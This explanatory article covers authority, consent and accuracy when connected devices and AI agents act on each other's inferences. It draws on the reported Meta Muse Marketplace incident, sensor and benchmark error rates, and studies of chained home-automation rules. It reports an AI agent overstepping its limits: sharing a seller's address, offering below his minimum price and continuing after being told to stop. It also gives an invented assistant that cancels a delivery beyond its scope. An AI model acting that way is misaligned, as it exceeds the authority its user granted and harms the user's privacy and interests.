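# Authority and consent when connected devices and AI agents act on each other's inferences about a user

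## What happens when one device acts on what another has inferred about you?

Connected devices and AI assistants routinely draw conclusions that their users never stated, such as that a person is away, asleep or willing to take a lower price. Such a conclusion is an *inference about a user*. Systems also pass these inferences to other systems, which act on them. A home hub may report to a thermostat that the house is empty, or an assistant may tell a shop's software that its user wants to sell. When one system's output (an inference, a message or an action) causes the next system to act, the sequence is a *chain*, and it can end in something that nobody expressly ordered. People usually check an action by asking who ordered it, but in a chain that question often has no clear answer.

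### The keyboard sale

In September 2026, Meta introduced Muse, a personal AI agent. An *AI agent* is software, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta meant Muse to be more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot, and gave it a dedicated virtual machine in the company's cloud.

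Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings, which included a keyboard. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting, gives the buyer's side. A man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still for sale and got an immediate answer. He agreed on a price with the agent, thinking the whole time that he was writing to Robb, and the agent sent him Robb's address. Some hours later, he arrived at the building with his wife and daughter.

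Robb was out and knew nothing about it. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, took the times from a screenshot Robb posted. The buyer arrived around 9:15 in the evening, and Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" at 9:27. The buyer gave up and left at 9:38, and he gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then sent him an apology from Robb's account but didn't tell Robb what had happened until late that night.

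David Singleton of Meta's Superintelligence Labs gave the company's first response, saying he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that whenever Meta had looked into such complaints before, Muse had been "following direct instructions" and had sought permission properly. Sood (2026) noted at the time, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that this statement about other people's cases left Robb's open, because the screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used permissions he had already given.

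Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. When he asked Muse to take over his Marketplace messages, a prompt offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always." He chose "Allow Always," expecting Muse to still check with him before accepting an offer. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb later reviewed the activity with Meta and learned that this ongoing permission covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls." Robb does not seem to dispute how the permission worked, but he objects that permission to answer messages turned out to include permission to bring a stranger to his building. He says Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

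So Muse probably used a permission it already had, at least for the address, but other parts of the episode fit that explanation less well. For another item, Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged the error when Grantham-Philips asked about it for the Associated Press (*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, 2026). Robb also told Muse to stop giving out his address and then had friends test it. By his account, as Bot Mutiny relays it, five people still got the address.

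Muse also gave its own explanation in a message to Robb. It wrote that it had wrongly treated two separate things, the pickup location and the approval of automatic replies, as permission to share the address, and ended with "I never asked for consent." A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it may not match the process that produced the original reply. Meta's records of which permissions were active are better evidence of how that reply came about, even though Meta is an interested party.

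### Three kinds of system

Chains can form in home automation, in assistants that use tools, and between agents that call other agents.

Home automation is the simplest case. A hub (a small computer or an app that links the household's devices) runs *trigger-action rules* of the form "if this happens, do that," sometimes with an added condition. For example, a rule might turn on the hall light when the front door opens, but only after sunset. The hub applies a rule automatically whenever its trigger occurs and any condition is met, even if the person who wrote it forgot about it years ago. Because one rule's result can trigger another, a house can produce a chain of actions without any AI.

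A tool-using assistant chooses its steps as it goes instead of following a fixed rule. It runs the same kind of language model as a chatbot, but in a loop in which the model picks a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next one. The steps depend on the user's request and whatever data the assistant can reach. It can keep working while the user is elsewhere; closing the Muse app, for instance, does not stop Muse. An assistant can also reach conclusions that no household sensor could. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Assistant Uncovers a User's Family Location* (2026) reported that in early testing Muse could infer a user's location and detailed interests from connected accounts. In the headline case, the clue was an Amazon shipping address.

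Agents can also hand work to other agents. In an example from an essay by the technology publisher O'Reilly, an assistant books a meeting, summarizes a financial report and emails the highlights to three people by calling a calendar agent, a document agent and an email agent. According to the essay, in most current systems nobody has explicitly authorized the email agent to read the financial report. The logs may show only that one service called another.

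Two protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, gives applications built on language models a standard way to connect to tools, data sources and services. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) gives agents a standard way to find one another, describe what they can do, and coordinate across systems. An assistant might use MCP to read its user's calendar and A2A to arrange a time with a garage's booking agent. Neither protocol by itself establishes that a request originated in a person's decision. Various token formats and delegation records are meant to fill that gap.

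Connected devices and AI agents are increasingly combined in one product. The journalist Katie Paul reported that Meta designed Muse to work with a person's email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home apps, and that users choose which ones to connect. An assistant with those connections can read what a home hub has inferred about the user and write to a delivery company about it.

### The "away" chain

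An invented household shows how that might go. One person lives there. A hub follows the location of the resident's phone and listens to a motion sensor in the hall. The resident has connected an AI assistant to the hub in order to switch the lights by voice, and to an email account so that it can keep track of parcels. One morning this happens:

| Step | What sets it off | What the resident had allowed |
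|---|---|---|
| The hub changes its status to "away" | The phone is outside the boundary drawn around the house, and the hall sensor has registered no movement for 30 minutes | Presence detection, for heating only |
| The thermostat drops from 20°C to 16°C | The "away" status | Lower heating when nobody is home |
| The robot vacuum starts | The "away" status, through a ready-made rule in the vacuum's app | One cleaning a day, at any hour |
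| The assistant tells the courier's agent to cancel the afternoon delivery | The "away" status, together with a delivery notice in the resident's email | Tracking parcels and reporting on them |

Nothing here has malfunctioned, and each step follows sensibly enough from the one before. But the resident wanted the parcel and never asked for any of this.

The *principal* is the person or organization an agent acts for. The assistant acts for the resident and the courier's agent acts for the courier, so this short chain already has two principals with different interests. *Delegation* occurs when a principal, or an agent already acting for one, gives another party power to act. *Authority* is the power the principal has actually granted, and its *scope* is the set of limits on it: which actions, on what, for what purpose and for how long.

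People easily confuse authority with capability. The assistant in the example can cancel the delivery because it can reach the courier's agent, which accepts cancellations, but the resident never authorized it to do so. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, explains the difference by comparing human and machine delegates. A human employee generally understands that being able to do something is not the same as being allowed to. Software needs explicit controls to keep the two apart, and without them it acts up to the limit of what it can do. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an agent resembles handing someone "your keys and a to-do list." The keys are the capability, and the list is closer to the authority. Most people give an agent more access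 than the tasks on its list require.

*Consent* is a person's informed agreement to a particular use of information about them, or to a particular action. It overlaps with authority without being the same thing: the resident's agreement to presence detection concerns what the hub may do with information, while the instruction to clean once a day concerns what the vacuum may do to the floor. (Both words have legal meanings as well, which differ somewhat from these.)

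### Three questions about the same chain

With those terms, the problem in the "away" chain divides into three questions. Was the belief (what a system has recorded as fact about the person) true? Did the person agree to this use of it? Was the action within the authority the person had delegated? A small change to the household can change the answer to one question without changing the others.

Suppose the resident is asleep upstairs, and a friend has driven off with the resident's phone in the car. The "away" status is therefore false, but the thermostat still lowers the heating. The resident agreed to this use of presence detection and delegated this adjustment, so the only fault is the false inference. A more carefully worded permission would not have kept the resident from waking up cold, but a second sensor on the landing might have.

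Suppose instead that the resident is at work, so the "away" status is correct. The vacuum has the authority to clean once a day at any hour, but the resident agreed to presence detection for heating, and the vacuum's app has used it to decide when to clean. The resident may not mind that, but might mind that the app's history of cleaning times now doubles as a record of when the house is empty. Better sensors make this problem worse, because a more accurate status makes the record more revealing.

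With one more change to the example, only authority fails. Suppose the resident is at work and has agreed that the assistant may use the hub's status when handling parcels. The assistant reads "away," which is true and which it may use, and cancels the delivery. Its authority covered only tracking parcels and reporting on them. Cancelling one is *overreach*, an action outside the scope that the principal granted, even if the parcel would otherwise have sat on the step in the rain and the resident is glad it was cancelled. Bucci and Lu state that a system can perform a task accurately while operating outside its authority. They add that a system can also stay inside its authority and still do damage because somebody defined the scope badly.

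In the original story, the cancellation fails on use and authority. If the resident is also asleep upstairs, it fails on all three counts, and fixing one does not fix the others.

Real incidents also raise separate questions of accuracy and permission. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) described internal posts in which Meta employees reported odd behavior by Muse, which by then had more than 10 million downloads. One employee, who usually chatted with the agent about fishing weather and tides, received two bank balances. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the figures belonged to somebody else. If he was right, Muse had attached false information to him. Another employee got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Nothing in her post suggests that the reminder was wrong. She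 objected because, as far as she knew, she had not let Muse see other apps. A colleague found that Muse had access to notifications by default on Android phones. These individual posts don't show how often such things happen. Meta calls them isolated incidents, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026).

Muse plainly overreached when it went $100 below the minimum price Robb had set. Its sharing of his address is harder to classify. The address was correct, Robb had supplied it for pickups, and a buyer has to learn it at some point. The setting he chose also allowed Muse to send the message. But when he chose that setting, he expected the agent to answer questions and then check with him before closing a deal. Bucci and Lu describe a gap between the scope of authority as the principal understands it and the version a technical system records. They warn that a system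 may comply with the recorded version while departing from what the principal meant. On that reading, Meta can be right about the setting even if Robb is also right about what he had agreed to.

Sorting out such a case afterwards depends on *provenance*, the record of where a piece of information came from, what supports it and who has handled it. In the "away" chain, the hub's conclusion rests on a phone's position and half an hour without movement in one hallway. The thermostat receives only the word "away," and the courier's agent receives only an instruction to cancel. That instruction looks the same whether the resident dictated it or the assistant inferred it from the hub's status. If the instruction had included the two sensor readings, the courier's agent could at least have asked whether anyone was home.

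## How often are devices wrong about the people they observe?

A home sensor measures something physical, such as the carbon dioxide in a room or the movement of a wrist, and software uses that to estimate what the person is doing, such as whether they are away or asleep. The error rate depends heavily on what is being estimated. In one recent trial, for example, wristbands recognized more than 90% of their wearers' sleep but missed between 48% and 71% of the time the wearers lay awake.

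### Presence

Presence detection is the easiest case for following how a device gets from a signal to a belief. Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026) studied student apartments in Stockholm in *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*. A wall sensor recorded carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and the researchers used one reading every 30 seconds. People breathe out carbon dioxide, so the level tends to rise while someone is home and fall after they leave. The software uses the current readings and the change in carbon dioxide over the past 15 minutes to calculate a score for how likely it is that someone is there. It then compares the score with a cut-off and outputs either "occupied" or "vacant".

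The team trained and tuned three kinds of model on about two years of data from one apartment, then tested them on the next four months. All three labeled the apartment's occupancy correctly 82% to 84% of the time. Without the carbon dioxide readings, accuracy dropped to between 60% and 71%, and the model that scored 60% did so by labeling the apartment occupied the whole time.

The researchers also tested the models on three months of data from another apartment in the same building, where the accuracy of two of them fell to about 71%. The published figures for the third, a neural network, are identical to its results from the first apartment, probably by mistake. This was a fairly easy test because the sensors were alike and the tenants were again students, who mostly lived alone. A family house with a dog and an open window would probably be harder. Accuracy measured in the home where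 a model was trained can therefore overstate its accuracy in a similar apartment by more than ten percentage points.

Other detectors infer occupancy from phones. The living-room module described in *NeedForHeat DataGear* (2025), a Dutch system for studying home heating, sends out Bluetooth requests and counts the registered smartphones in range. It depends on residents leaving Bluetooth on, and a phone left on its charger makes an empty house look occupied. Motion sensors can miss a person who is sitting still, making an occupied house look empty. *Experimental study on surveillance video-based indoor occupancy measurement with occupant-centric control* (2026) lists other signals, including door sensors, Wi-Fi and the electricity drawn at the plug. It also notes that models that predict occupancy carry over poorly to other times and buildings, because people change their schedules and unplanned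 things happen.

### Why a 95% accurate detector can be wrong a third of the time

Suppose the resident in the "away" chain works from home, so the house is empty only 10% of the time, and the hub's detector is right 95% of the time whether or not anyone is in. Out of 1,000 random moments, the house is empty for 100, and the detector correctly reports "away" for 95 of them. Someone is home for the other 900, and the detector wrongly reports "away" for 45. Of the 140 "away" reports, 95 are true, or about 68%. Someone would therefore be home nearly a third of the times the thermostat turns down the heating.

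In general, if *b* is the share of time the house is empty (the *base rate*), *s* the chance of an "away" report when it is empty, and *f* the chance of one when it is not, then

share of "away" reports that are true = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The same detector therefore gives much more reliable reports in some households than in others, and at some hours than at others:

| Share of time the house is empty | "Away" reports that are true, one detector | Two independent detectors that must agree |
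|---|---|---|
| 40% (a resident who works in an office) | 93% | more than 99% |
| 10% (a resident who works from home) | 68% | 98% |
| 1% (perhaps the small hours of the night) | 16% | 78% |

Real detectors can do worse. The published scores of the Stockholm neural network imply that it detected about 75% of the moments when its home apartment was empty and wrongly reported it vacant during about 11% of the moments when it was occupied. The apartment was empty roughly 40% of the time, and about 82% of the "vacant" labels were true. In a house that is empty 10% of the time, fewer than half of the "vacant" labels from a detector with the same error rates would be true.

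The last column of the table shows how much a second detector can help. Two detectors that err independently both report "away" in an occupied house only 0.25% of the time (5% of 5%), which raises the share of "away" reports that are true from 68% to about 98%. Because both must detect an absence, they catch about 90% of absences instead of 95%.

But a second report adds confidence only if its errors are independent of the first's, and in a connected home they often aren't. If the hub and the assistant both locate the resident by the same phone, both will be wrong when that phone is left in a friend's car. The second report then adds no information, so the figure stays at 68%. Different hardware can also be wrong at the same time. If the resident is asleep upstairs while the phone is away, the hub's hall sensor will probably detect no one, which wrongly supports the phone's location.

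### Sleep

Sleep trackers measure wrist movement with an accelerometer and pulse with a light sensor that follows blood flow under the skin. The manufacturer's algorithm uses these measurements to sort the night into sleep and waking. Researchers check the result against polysomnography, a laboratory recording of brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone that a technician scores in 30-second segments.

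*A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) compared the devices with laboratory sleep recordings from 62 adults. Each adult spent one night in an Antwerp sleep laboratory wearing two to four of the devices. When the laboratory recording showed sleep, the devices agreed 92% to 96% of the time. When it showed waking, they agreed only 29% (Garmin Vivosmart 4) to 52% (Apple Watch Series 8) of the time. Someone lying still with a book looks much like someone asleep. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* reports the same error in a 2023 test of 11 devices on 75 people.

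This would not show up in a single accuracy figure. The Antwerp participants were awake for roughly a sixth of the night, so a wristband that always reported "asleep" would be right more than 80% of the time. But it would be useless for a home that silences the doorbell once its resident has fallen asleep, because it would never detect that the resident was still awake. Rings may do better. A 2025 review, *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, gives figures for the third-generation Oura Ring of about 94% for sleep and 73% to 75% for waking, which means the ring still records about a quarter of waking time as sleep.

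These percentages also leave out the nights with nothing to score. Although the Antwerp staff charged and synced every device, Schyvens and colleagues lost some or all of the data from 18 of 43 nights with the Garmin and 15 of 35 with the Apple Watch. Most people look after their watches less carefully than a sleep laboratory does. A hub that receives no data still has to show some status, and may keep showing the last one.

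### Identity

Many automations also depend on who is there. Face and voice recognition systems compare a new sample with a stored one and accept a match when the similarity passes a cut-off. With a higher cut-off, they mistake fewer visitors for the resident but reject the resident more often, so the manufacturer's choice of cut-off determines which mistake the household sees more often.

Most household sensors don't record who set them off. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* (2026) studies homes where several people share a magnetic switch on the fridge, a smart plug on the stove and pressure mats on the chairs. The software infers who set off each sensor from each resident's recent activity and from simple physical limits, such as that a person on a pressure mat can't also be in the bathroom. Because each assignment depends on earlier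 ones, one mistake can cause others. If the software attributes a midnight trip to the medicine cabinet to the wrong person, it may then misplace both residents for some time.

### Camera footage

Cameras give software more information, and recent models can describe a clip in a sentence. In *OpenHome*, Wang, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested such models for Wyze Labs, a maker of home cameras. They wrote 2,254 multiple-choice questions about 1,118 real clips, with four options for each. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, answered 81.2% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It still got nearly one in five wrong, even though the correct answer was always among the options. Software in a home camera has to describe a clip without such a list.

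*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an older test that used models from 2024. The models had to judge whether anything abnormal, such as a fall or a bear in the yard, was happening in 1,203 home-camera videos. Without further guidance, the commercial models were right 57% to 71% of the time. The researchers found the videos on YouTube, and a little over half showed something abnormal or possibly abnormal. Home cameras mostly record ordinary activity, so the models' accuracy in real use could be different.

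Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model in that first round, caught 81% of the abnormal clips, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 42% of the normal ones. If one clip in a hundred is abnormal, which may be too high for a quiet street, the base-rate formula shows that only about one alert in fifty would be real. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but any test in which half the clips are abnormal will overstate how far a household can trust an alert.

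User complaints suggest what these mistakes look like at home. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* describes Home Brief, a daily overview of what happened in the house. According to Android Authority, one user's brief apparently described activity during 24 hours when nobody had been home. Another user wrote that indoor cameras identified a passing car's lights as a person moving in the room. These anecdotes can't establish an error rate, but they show a mistake that would matter when one device acts on another's inference, since a hub relying on the camera would have switched the house from "away" to "home."

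### Vague commands

Assistants also have to infer what people want. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation*, give the example request "make the bedroom ready for sleep." Their assistant breaks it into plausible subtasks, such as adjusting the air conditioner and dimming the light, finds the device commands for each, and then chooses the temperature and brightness from what it knows of the user's preferences. When it has no evidence of a preference, it picks a cautious default and flags the choice for the user to review. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) gives the assistant more clues by pairing spoken requests with gestures, sounds, positions in the room and the speaker's identity.

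*SMH-Bench* (2026) measures how well models control devices in a simulated home. For each of its 1,100 tasks, a program checks whether the right devices ended up in the right state and the others stayed as they were. The researchers tested 13 models, all since overtaken by newer ones, in two settings. In the first, a model saw the whole state of the home and answered in one go. In the second, it could look up devices and act step by step. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in both, with 83.5% in the first and 85.2% in the second. Working step by step, it completed 90% of tasks in small apartments and 79% in a large house with 135 devices.

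Models handled ambiguous requests, such as "the room is too dark," better when they looked around first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 73% to 92%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 61% to 91%. Models did less well at setting up automations, which are rules that run later. The best score was about 71%, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 65% to 49% when it worked step by step. A wrong rule is also worse than a wrong action because it keeps running.

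The researchers sorted the failures of four models, which shows how often each acted when it should have asked a question. If a living room has both a fan and an air conditioner, for instance, an assistant told that the room is hot should ask which one to adjust. These are counts from the one-go setting:

| Model | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 14 |
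| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 60 |

Not every ambiguous task called for a question, so the counts cannot be converted into a rate, but they suggest a trade-off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed most often but asked few unnecessary questions, while GPT-5.4 guessed about half as often but asked four times as many.

People also shorten their requests as they get used to an assistant. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PEC-Home*, built 1,780 simulated dialogues in which a request shrinks in four steps. The first version names the room, the device, the operation and the setting. The last leaves out most of this, as in "Could you take care of it for me tonight?" Ten models, mostly from 2024, had to produce the exact command the user meant. With past dialogue to search, GPT-4o got 93% of the full requests right in households of three people, but only 56% of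 the shortest ones. Without past dialogue, it got about 1% of the shortest right, as expected when the requests omit most of the necessary details.

The test did not allow a model to reply with a question, so it measures how well models guess, not whether they would ask when they should. It is also strict enough to count as an error an air conditioner that came on at 07:00 when the user's habit was 07:13. Other errors would be more noticeable, as when a model asked to handle "the aromatherapy setup" turned on the living room diffuser at an intensity of 80, but the user meant the one on the balcony. Shan and colleagues sampled 100 errors by a smaller model and found that 38 came from ignoring the earlier dialogue and 39 from leaving out the room or choosing the wrong one.

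Both benchmarks are easier than a real house in one respect, because the simulated home's record of its own state is always correct. When an *SMH-Bench* task is to turn off the lights except in rooms where there is activity, the rooms marked as active really are. In the "away" chain, an assistant that interprets 92% of vague requests correctly would be relying on a status that is correct 68% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, it would get both right a little over 60% of the time.

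### How a probability becomes a yes or no

Much of this software calculates some measure of uncertainty and then discards it. The Stockholm models produce a score, and the researchers chose the cut-off that best balanced missed occupants against false detections in earlier data. The apartment then gets the same label whether it is almost certainly empty or only slightly more likely to be empty than occupied.

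There are ordinary engineering reasons for this. A trigger-action rule needs a condition that is either true or false, and the formats that devices use to report their state usually work the same way. A motion sensor in *SmartBench* (2026) can report motion, no motion or "unknown," and the presence sensor in *SMH-Bench* has only "yes" and "no," although the same home reports temperature as a number. Passing on the raw score wouldn't always help. One of the Stockholm models outputs a distance from a dividing line, which isn't a probability, and another company's thermostat couldn't use it sensibly unless somebody first worked out how often each score is right.

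Still, the next device loses the probability, which it needs because how sure a system should be before it acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If *p* is the chance that the house is empty, acting makes sense when *p* times the gain from being right exceeds (1 − *p*) times the loss from being wrong. At 68%, that holds only if the loss is less than about twice the gain. Turning the heating down a few degrees may well pass that test, but cancelling a delivery probably doesn't. If a wrong cancellation is ten times as bad as a right one is good, the assistant should be at least 91% sure before cancelling. But the thermostat and the assistant both receive only "away," based on a cut-off that somebody chose without either action in mind.

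The plain label also omits the source of the report, so the assistant cannot tell whether two reports of "away" come from two independent sensors or from one phone counted twice. Similarly, a sample alert from Google, "Alex holding flowers • Now," doesn't show how closely the face matched, so a lock or an assistant that acts on it cannot distinguish a clear view of Alex from a poor view of his brother. The first handover usually removes the uncertainty, and later ones can alter the claim further.

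The assistant that Yu and colleagues built preserves some of that uncertainty a little longer, because it flags its uncertain choices to the user before it runs anything. Once the user approves the plan, though, the air conditioner receives only a temperature.

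## What goes wrong when home automations set one another off?

A home can do something nobody wanted even when every sensor in it works properly, because its rules respond to one another's results. Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe an apartment with three rules:

- The robot vacuum cleans on a regular schedule.
- When the motion sensor in the entrance hall detects movement, the hub turns on a "presence" flag.
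- When the presence flag comes on during the day, the front door unlocks.

The vacuum starts while everyone is out. It drives through the hall, the motion sensor detects it, the hub turns on the flag, and the door unlocks. A resident could reread all three rules without noticing the problem, because none of them mentions that the vacuum passes the sensor.

The sensor correctly detected movement, and the lock did what its rule allowed. The mistake lies in the flag, which records only that something moved in the hall, though other rules treat it as a sign that a person is there. A more sensitive sensor would not fix this, because it would also detect the vacuum.

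### Triggers, conditions and actions

A hub checks a rule's condition only when the trigger occurs, so a condition can't start a rule by itself. For example, a rule that turns on the hall light when the front door opens after sunset does nothing if the door is already open when the sun sets.

Two rules form a chain when the first rule's action triggers the second. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), Wang, Datta and colleagues distinguish explicit links from implicit ones. In an explicit link, the action and the trigger belong to the same device or service. For example, one rule unlocks the door, and another sends a text message whenever the door unlocks. An implicit link runs through something the devices share, such as the air in a room. One rule turns on the heater when somebody is home, and another opens the window when the room gets hot. A careful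 reader could find the explicit link in the list of rules, but to find the implicit one they would also have to know that the heater and the thermometer are in the same room.

### Covert rules

In *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018) call the result of such a chain a *covert rule*, because the home behaves as if it had an extra rule that nobody wrote. Suppose one rule turns on the TV when the resident sends a voice message, and another opens the window when the TV comes on and the temperature is above 30°C. On a hot day, the message also opens the window. The resident only wanted the TV on in time for a live show, but the window stays open until they get home.

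The researchers also looked for covert rules among 90 real apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform. Three of the apps could combine to unlock a door:

1. Curling Iron turns on a set of outlets when a sensor detects motion.
2. Switch Changes Mode changes the mode of the home (a general status such as "home," "away" or "night") when a switch goes on or off.
3. Make It So restores a saved set of positions for switches, locks and thermostats whenever the home enters a particular mode.

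If the saved set includes an unlocked door, motion in front of a sensor can unlock the door. This depends on how the household sets up the apps. To find every possible combination, the researchers assumed that two apps controlling the same type of device controlled the same device.

### Rules that undo each other

In *self-disabling*, one rule's action triggers a second rule that reverses it. For example, one rule turns on the air conditioner when it is hot and someone comes to the front door, and another turns it off when the home's electricity use passes a limit. If the air conditioner pushes the home over the limit, the second rule turns it off as soon as it comes on. Chi and colleagues found two SmartThings apps that could do this, but only in a home already close to its limit. A household might use both apps for months before the conflict appears, for instance on a hot evening when the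 oven is also on.

Rules can also undo each other without forming a chain. One SmartThings app reversed the state of a set of appliances and locks when the user tapped a button, and another locked the door when the user left. Someone who walked out and then tapped the button to lock up would unlock the door the other app had just locked. When two rules respond to the same event with opposite commands, the result can depend on timing. Chi and colleagues set up two such rules for a window opener and got four different results: on, off, on then off, and off then on.

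Other interference is harder to notice because nothing visible happens. Suppose a burglar alert can go off only when a floor lamp is on, and a second rule turns off that lamp at night to save energy. The alert may then fail to go off when it should, even though the second rule neither triggers nor reverses it.

### Loops

A loop occurs when a chain of automations triggers its first rule again. If one rule turns on the lights below 30 lux (a measure of brightness) and another turns them off above 50 lux, lamps bright enough to raise the reading past 50 will keep flashing. This can damage the lamps and may cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A single SmartThings app, Light Up the Night, contained both rules.

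Online accounts can form loops too. Wang and colleagues found one among the rules published on IFTTT ("if this then that"), a web service that connects devices and online accounts. One rule phoned the user whenever a new appointment appeared in their calendar, and another added an appointment whenever the user missed a call. A user who ignored one call would get another, and the calendar would fill with pointless appointments. The longest loop the researchers observed contained nine rules.

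### Links through the room

The heater and the window can also form a loop. The heater warms the room until the window opens, the room cools, and the heater comes on again. Wang and colleagues point out that a burglar could use the link between the two. If a voice command starts the heater, someone who can get that command to the smart speaker may be able to open the window without touching it.

Automations can also set one another off through light. In another example from Chi and colleagues, one rule turns off the lamp after a period without motion, and another opens the curtains when a room is too dark during the day. If someone takes a daytime nap with the curtains closed and a lamp on, the first rule could turn off the lamp, making the room dark enough for the second to open the curtains.

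Automations can also interfere with each other through a shared power connection. Marghalani and colleagues describe a rule that turns off a living-room plug at night to save energy and another that turns on a security camera when the home enters "away" mode. If the camera gets its power from that plug, it will be off at night even when everyone is out.

Some automations affect one another through the signal that a home uses to infer where its owner is. One IFTTT rule kept the home alarm armed from 10:00 every morning until the owner's phone joined the home Wi-Fi. Another rule turned off the Wi-Fi at 9:55. The phone then couldn't connect to show that the owner was home, so the first rule armed the alarm while the owner was still inside.

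### How common are these problems?

*Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) provided the first large-scale estimate. It examined 19,323 different rules that people had published on IFTTT, which then called them recipes and later renamed them applets. The researchers labeled every trigger and action by who could find out about it and who could cause it. A recipe failed if it passed information to a wider audience or let a less trusted source control a more trusted action. For example, a recipe that publishes every new phone photo on Flickr fails the first test, because the next photo may be of a passport. A recipe that sets the phone's wallpaper to the top photo on a Reddit forum fails the second, because strangers choose the photo.

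About half of the recipes failed at least one test. According to the researchers' slides on the study, *Security & Privacy Flaws in End-User IoT Programming*, 17% failed only on secrecy, 23% only on control, and 10% on both. Some of these failures may be harmless, since someone who posts a daily step count to Twitter probably wants other people to see it. Where the right label depended on a user's settings, the researchers made the more cautious choice, such as treating a cloud folder as shared when it could have been private.

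In that study, Surbatovich and colleagues mostly examined single recipes, but they also estimated that a person with 30 recipes would have, on average, at least two that formed a chain. More than half of those chains contained a recipe that had failed a test.

Wang and colleagues then used a tool called iRuler to examine whole sets of rules. They collected 315,393 applets, but IFTTT does not reveal which ones each person has installed, so they simulated households' rule sets. They built sets of 2 to 60 rules by moving at random through a map of which applets can set off others, favoring those with many installations. iRuler found at least one potential problem in 66% of the sets.

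Several choices push this figure up. The method of picking applets probably produced more linked rules than a real household would have. The researchers also assumed that every possible link works, so that a heater always warms the room enough to open the window. They ignored the conditions in the applets because they could not see them. The most common problem was duplication, in which two rules carry out the same action. A duplicate payment or dose of medicine matters, but a duplicate notification is only annoying.

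Another of their estimates excludes duplication and treats all the applets one author published as a single household's, assuming that people use what they write. By this estimate, about one in five authors with at least ten active rules would have a loop, a conflict or a reversal. This may be closer to what a household would notice, although authors may not run all their applets at once.

In *SAFECHAIN*, Hsu, Chiang and Hsiao (2019) surveyed 79 people who had used IFTTT to find out whether people would adopt rules that chain. Each participant rated their willingness to use 34 rules on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the rules came from the researchers' examples of dangerous chains, and the other half from an ordinary search of the IFTTT website. Participants saw each rule separately, in random order.

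For the four chains of two rules, between 46% and 79% of participants counted as willing. In the most popular pair, which was also one of the worst, the first rule turns an email into a calendar event and the second sends a payment when a calendar event has a certain format. Together they let a stranger request money by email and receive it automatically.

However, the researchers counted a score of 3, the middle of the scale, as willing, and participants clearly preferred the ordinary rules. For households of three, Hsu and colleagues took the highest of the three scores for each rule and found that 78% of possible groups would accept every rule from the examples. That assumes the keenest member always gets their way. The survey shows that people don't reject such rules on sight, but it can't show how many would install them.

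The best evidence on rules in actual use comes from *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 28 people from home automation forums and used a browser extension to collect all 732 of their applets, which they counted as 743 rules because a few applets had several actions. An updated version of the 2017 labels flagged 57% of the rules, about the same share as before.

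The researchers then read the titles of the flagged rules, grouped them by what they did, and asked participants about their sharing settings. This review ruled out most of the apparent risk. Of the rules that failed on control, 64% only wrote to a log or notified the user. Participants who saved data to cloud folders said they did not share them. About 3% of all the rules posed a realistic risk of leaking something, and 8.6% posed a serious risk of letting someone else control something.

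Four of the 28 people said an applet had harmed them or had not worked as expected. One was at Disneyland when he turned on his phone's location settings. The first reading arrived before the phone had found its position, so the IFTTT app treated him as still at home, and his front door unlocked. Another participant found an unwanted post on his Facebook page and couldn't tell which of his applets had made it.

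### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap arises because the studies counted different things. iRuler's 66% is the share of rule sets with at least one failure. Thirty rules make 435 pairs. If only one pair in 400 interacted badly, independently of the others, about two-thirds of homes with 30 rules would still have at least one bad interaction. A high rate among households is therefore compatible with a very low rate among pairs of rules.

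The researchers also had different information about the rules. Surbatovich et al. and Wang et al. worked from published descriptions and examined what could happen, while Cobb et al. knew something about how people were using each rule and examined what was likely to happen. Cobb et al. provide the better estimate for single rules, although their sample was small, almost entirely male, and drawn from forums that people with bad experiences may have left.

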